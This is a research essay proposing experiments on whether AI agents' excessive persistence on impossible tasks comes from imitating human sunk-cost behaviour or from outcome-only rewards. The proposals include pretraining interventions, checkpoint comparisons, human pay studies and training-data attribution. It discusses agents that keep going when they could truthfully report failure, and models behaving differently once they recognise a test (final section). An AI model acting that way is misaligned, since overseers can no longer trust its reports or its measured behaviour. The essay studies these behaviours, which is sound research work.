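Changing only the last part of the training text requires less training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base model training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used only 27 million tokens to give a model an unusual concern for animal welfare. About half came from synthetic documents and the rest from educational web pages, while a control model was trained on the same number of tokens from web pages alone. A similar comparison could test the effect of adding stories about stopping, but not of removing the original stories, because the model would already have learned from them.

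Geodesic Research, the non-profit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, plans to study whether tendencies from pretraining survive reinforcement learning on long tasks. Adding a second reward, given for reporting failure, would turn that work into the crossed design.

### Following one model through training

A design that takes fewer resources tracks a single model through training. Researchers save copies of the base model, the model after instruction tuning, and the model at several points during reinforcement learning, then test every copy on the same impossible tasks. If shared incentives explain the excess persistence, it should grow during training that rewards only outcomes, whereas if imitation explains it, a suitable prompt should already produce it in the base model.

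The main confound is that the model's abilities also improve during training. A base model that can barely use its tools may stop because it has lost track of the task, while a later copy may continue because it has learned that it usually succeeds. Researchers should therefore record each copy's estimate of its chance of success, p, and compare decisions made at similar estimates.

A low score in the base model can also mislead. The base models that Itzhak and colleagues tested showed almost no belief bias until instruction tuning, but when they swapped the instruction data, the results suggested that the models' biases as a whole came mainly from pretraining.

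One remedy is to give each saved copy the same short course of reinforcement learning and compare how it responds. Clay and colleagues did something similar with copies of OLMo 3 from three stages of training, using random rewards. All three copies' output became less predictable, but the change began later in copies that had already had more training. If a little outcome-only training makes one base model persistent but barely affects another, the two models' pretraining probably differs in a way that affects persistence.

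Researchers have measured refusals before and after reinforcement learning and tracked representations of pleasantness through the training of OLMo. No published study seems to have tracked excess persistence through every stage of an agent's training.

### Agents that never read human text

An agent that learns only from rewards can't have picked up the habit from human text. If such agents persist too long, rewards are enough to produce the behaviour, though this wouldn't prove that rewards produce it in language models.

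Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained twelve agents in a simulated world with two patches of food. A patch gave less reward the longer an agent stayed, and became full again once the agent entered the other one. The agents could leave whenever they liked but earned nothing while travelling. The marginal value theorem, a standard result in the study of foraging, says that an agent should leave when

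current reward per step < average reward per step, including travel.

The agents stayed in patches 15.8 steps too long on average. When Wispinski and colleagues allowed for the discounting of future rewards in the agents' training, the excess fell to 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero. Discounting makes leaving a poor patch less attractive because the rewards elsewhere come later. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, a reward 58 steps away is worth only 56% as much as one now.

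People and other animals also tend to stay too long in computer versions of this task. The similarity can't have come from human text, and it doesn't require a sunk cost effect. Researchers should therefore calculate the best policy for the reward an agent actually had in training, including any discounting, before calling its behaviour irrational.

In *The Courage to Stop*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) describe a "sunk cost fallacy" in ordinary reinforcement learning, where simulated robots continue bad attempts until time runs out. They added a rule that ends an attempt when its predicted reward falls below the median for recent attempts at the same step. The rule is more lenient when the agent still has a lot to learn from the situation. It made several algorithms learn faster, by about 30% on one task.

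This shows that finishing every attempt can be wasteful, but not that the robots had a sunk cost bias. The original robots had no way to stop, much like the language models in the main runs of *ImpossibleBench*. Even with the new rule, the decision came from a threshold outside the agent's own choice of actions. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether robots in the same situation behaved differently after spending more effort.

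A better experiment would make stopping one of the agent's actions. For example, researchers could train small networks in mazes, some with no exit, and reward one group only for getting out. A second group would also get a smaller reward for stopping in a maze with no exit. The first group should learn never to stop, because that is the best policy for its reward. To test the explanations, the researchers would then penalize each step and reward both groups for stopping correctly. The shared-incentive account predicts that the first group's habit of continuing will last for a while under the new rule. The imitation account makes no prediction about networks that were never trained on text, but if they make the same mistakes as language models, there is less left for imitation to explain.

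The main confound is that time spent in a maze is also evidence about whether it has an exit. To find a sunk cost effect, researchers would have to compare networks that are at the same point and have the same information, but took journeys of different lengths to get there. Animal experiments can control some of the learner's past experience. *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, for example, varied how much food pigeons had earned from long efforts. With artificial agents, researchers can control every reward the learner has received.

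Very small language models could connect these experiments to the crossed design. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains small language agents from scratch for shopping, household tasks and a survival game. Before reinforcement learning, the survival-game agent never wrote the label that introduces its action more than once in a response. After training with rewards from the game, it repeated the label in 72% of responses. Repeating a label is different from persisting with a task, but this habit appeared only after reward training. Training models this small should also take little enough compute to repeat many times with different texts.

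### Varying what happened before the decision

Another experiment changes what an agent has already done and leaves its training alone. Suppose a job has several identical parts, only one part remains, and the chance and cost of finishing it are the same in every condition. The prompt states both. The researchers then vary the history:

| Condition | Calls already made | Parts finished | Who did the work |
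|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 1 of 2 | The agent |
| More spent | 40 | 1 of 2 | The agent |
| Nearer the end | 10 | 9 of 10 | The agent |
| Someone else's work | 10 | 1 of 2 | Another agent |

Because every condition leaves one part to finish, an agent that follows the stopping rule should make the same decision in all of them. If outcome-only rewards taught the agent to continue while it has any chance of success, the changes shouldn't affect its decision either. If the agent imitates people, it should be more willing to continue when more has gone into the job, when the end is near, or when the failing work is its own rather than another agent's.

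The confound is that the history can also change how much work the agent expects to remain. An agent that needed 40 calls to finish one part may reasonably doubt that the other will take only a few, even if the prompt says it will. A reward-trained agent might also treat a long effort as a sign that success is near, if long efforts often succeeded during training. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the agent a reason for the earlier calls that no longer applies, such as a server fault that has since been repaired.

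If researchers let agents build up their own histories, the agents that have made 40 calls may be the ones that were always going to continue. Ott and colleagues identified this problem in the rat experiments. Assigning histories at random solves it but makes the agent's ownership of its history less convincing, because the agent didn't do the work.

Xiao and Yu have run part of this design in their search task. They varied who had done the work, which had no detectable effect, and gave agents histories of 0, 2, 5 or 10 steps along a dead end. But a longer history provided both more to copy and more effort to regret. They also didn't vary how close the agent was to finishing.

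### Paying people under both rules

None of the experiments so far tests whether people and agents share the incentive. Such a test requires people to do the same tasks as the agents under both reward rules. Researchers could ask programmers to fix small programs, some with contradictory tests, and randomly assign each programmer to one of two groups. One group would earn money only for programs that pass. The other would also earn money for correctly reporting that a program can't pass.

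In a hypothetical result, people continue on 50% of impossible tasks under the first rule and 30% under the second, while agents trained with the matching rewards continue on 60% and 20%. This would support the shared-incentive account, because the same change in incentives moves both groups in the same direction. If people's rates were instead 50% and 48%, the reward would explain the agents' persistence but not the people's. The imitation account allows either result for people, but it predicts that the agents will persist about as much under both rewards, because neither reward changes the human text they learned from.

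A programmer who reads about a pay rule is more like an agent whose prompt describes the grading than a model that has completed thousands of rewarded tasks. To imitate training, researchers could give people many practice tasks under one rule, then pay everyone a flat fee and see who still persists. Persisting would still take people's own time and effort, so the researchers should penalize the agents for each extra turn.

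The main confound is that people also want things other than money. In *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, some participants kept a solution they had worked on even though another gave them a better chance of winning money. The paper suggests they wanted to keep feeling competent. Someone with this motive might refuse to report failure under either pay rule.

If people acquire the sunk cost effect as they grow up, they might learn it from rewards, from other people or from stories, so the question of incentives or imitation applies to them as well as to agents. *Young Children Do Not Anticipate That Sunk Costs Lead to Irrational Choices* describes an experiment in which 135 children and 150 adults predicted which of two identical objects a character would keep, when one had been easy to collect and the other difficult. Adults took the effort into account, but children aged four to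 six did not. Six-year-olds also ignored effort when they predicted their own choices.

Two studies each cover part of this experiment. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* measured persistence in people and language models on the same scale, the indifference point, but did not compare two pay rules. Schweitzer and colleagues compared paid and unpaid goals, but only in people, and they measured false reports instead of persistence. Nobody appears to have given people and agents the same impossible tasks under both rules.

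### Tracing a decision to training documents

Training-data attribution estimates which training documents made a model's decision more likely. One common approach calculates how the model's internal settings would have to change to make the decision more likely, and compares this with how a particular document changes those settings during training. If the two changes are similar, the document probably contributed to the decision.

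Researchers could use training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced an output, to study an agent's decision to retry an impossible task. If the agent is imitating people, documents about people who carry on after setbacks should rank highly. If the agent learned the habit from rewards, successful rollouts from reinforcement learning should score highest, provided that the method can compare rollouts with documents.

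A document can score high because it resembles the decision in ways unrelated to persistence. A page about a failing test shares much of its vocabulary with a coding agent's transcript, whether its writer persists or quits. Researchers can check by retraining one small model without the highest-ranked documents and another without the same amount of similar text chosen at random. If the highest-ranked documents cause persistence, it should fall more in the first model. But persistence may come from millions of documents that each contribute very little, in which case removing the top few thousand would change almost nothing.

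Tice and colleagues report that other researchers have used attribution to trace bad behaviour to particular training examples. They have released their own models and list applying attribution to them as future work. Using attribution to study excess persistence is still only a proposal.

### Practical obstacles

Several of these designs require a base model to work as an agent, which most base models do poorly. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that early training gives its base model broad knowledge but doesn't specify how to solve long tasks. Researchers can put examples of tool use in the prompt or give the model a short course of instruction tuning, but the examples may teach it when to stop. If every example ends in success, the model may learn that persisting leads to success. A fair test would use equal numbers of examples that end in success and examples that end in a truthful report of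 failure, or leave out the endings.

Recent web text causes another problem. It may contain transcripts of AI agents, so a habit in a new base model could still come from an older agent's rewards. Using older text avoids this problem, but adding synthetic stories can bring it back. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write their documents, including GPT-5 Mini and a reasoning version of OLMo 3. If such models wrote the altered stories for the crossed design, their habits might appear in the text. Using the same models to write the stories for both corpora would at least keep this influence equal.

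Filtering persistence out of the training data would be difficult. A list of words can find many discussions of AI, but no such list exists for stories about people who should have given up. Tice and colleagues' filter for discussion of AI already flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter for dangerous knowledge that caught 98% of its target but removed more than 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it removed was harmless. A filter for persistence might remove ordinary accounts of debugging, which teach the model to fix programs.

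Filtering the training text could make imitation seem to explain persistence even if it doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning method greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed with Llama. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen having already learned to check and correct its work in earlier training. If filtering leaves a model without these skills, the model may give up on impossible tasks because it never learned to debug. Testing it on solvable tasks would reveal this.

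Filtering smaller pieces of text would help. When Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering individual tokens reduced that knowledge as much as filtering whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. For persistence, a filter could keep the technical content of a bug report and remove only the sentences where the writer decides to try again. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared filters of different strengths for dangerous biological knowledge. The strictest filter removed the most and lowered scores on general knowledge tests by less than one percentage point. Using two strengths here would show whether persistence falls further when the filter removes more of the stories.

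*Beyond Data Filtering* also discusses methods that confine particular knowledge to chosen parameters during training, so that researchers can delete it later. In principle, one pretraining run could then provide both base models for the crossed design. These methods still work when the labels miss some of the target material, but researchers developed them to isolate knowledge, and a habit such as persistence may be harder to confine.

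Even a precise filter could change more than persistence. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers predicted that removing text about misaligned AI would leave models with a much poorer understanding of AI. Similarly, a model that has never read about people who persisted too long might be worse at recognising that mistake.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI warns that midtraining on stories about good and bad AI could make models better at noticing tests without improving their behaviour. Stories about hopeless tasks could have the same effect. Researchers can hide impossible tasks among many ordinary ones and ask the model afterwards whether it suspected a test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* compared prompts that named an experiment with prompts that did not, and proposes adding prompts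 that name the wrong one. If a model's behaviour changes to match the false label, the model is responding to the label rather than the task.

Xiao and Yu also couldn't give Claude Fable 5 a dead-end history, because its safety layer blocks invented records of tool use. Researchers would have to let models like this reach the dead end themselves, which brings back the problem that only agents that didn't stop earlier have long histories.
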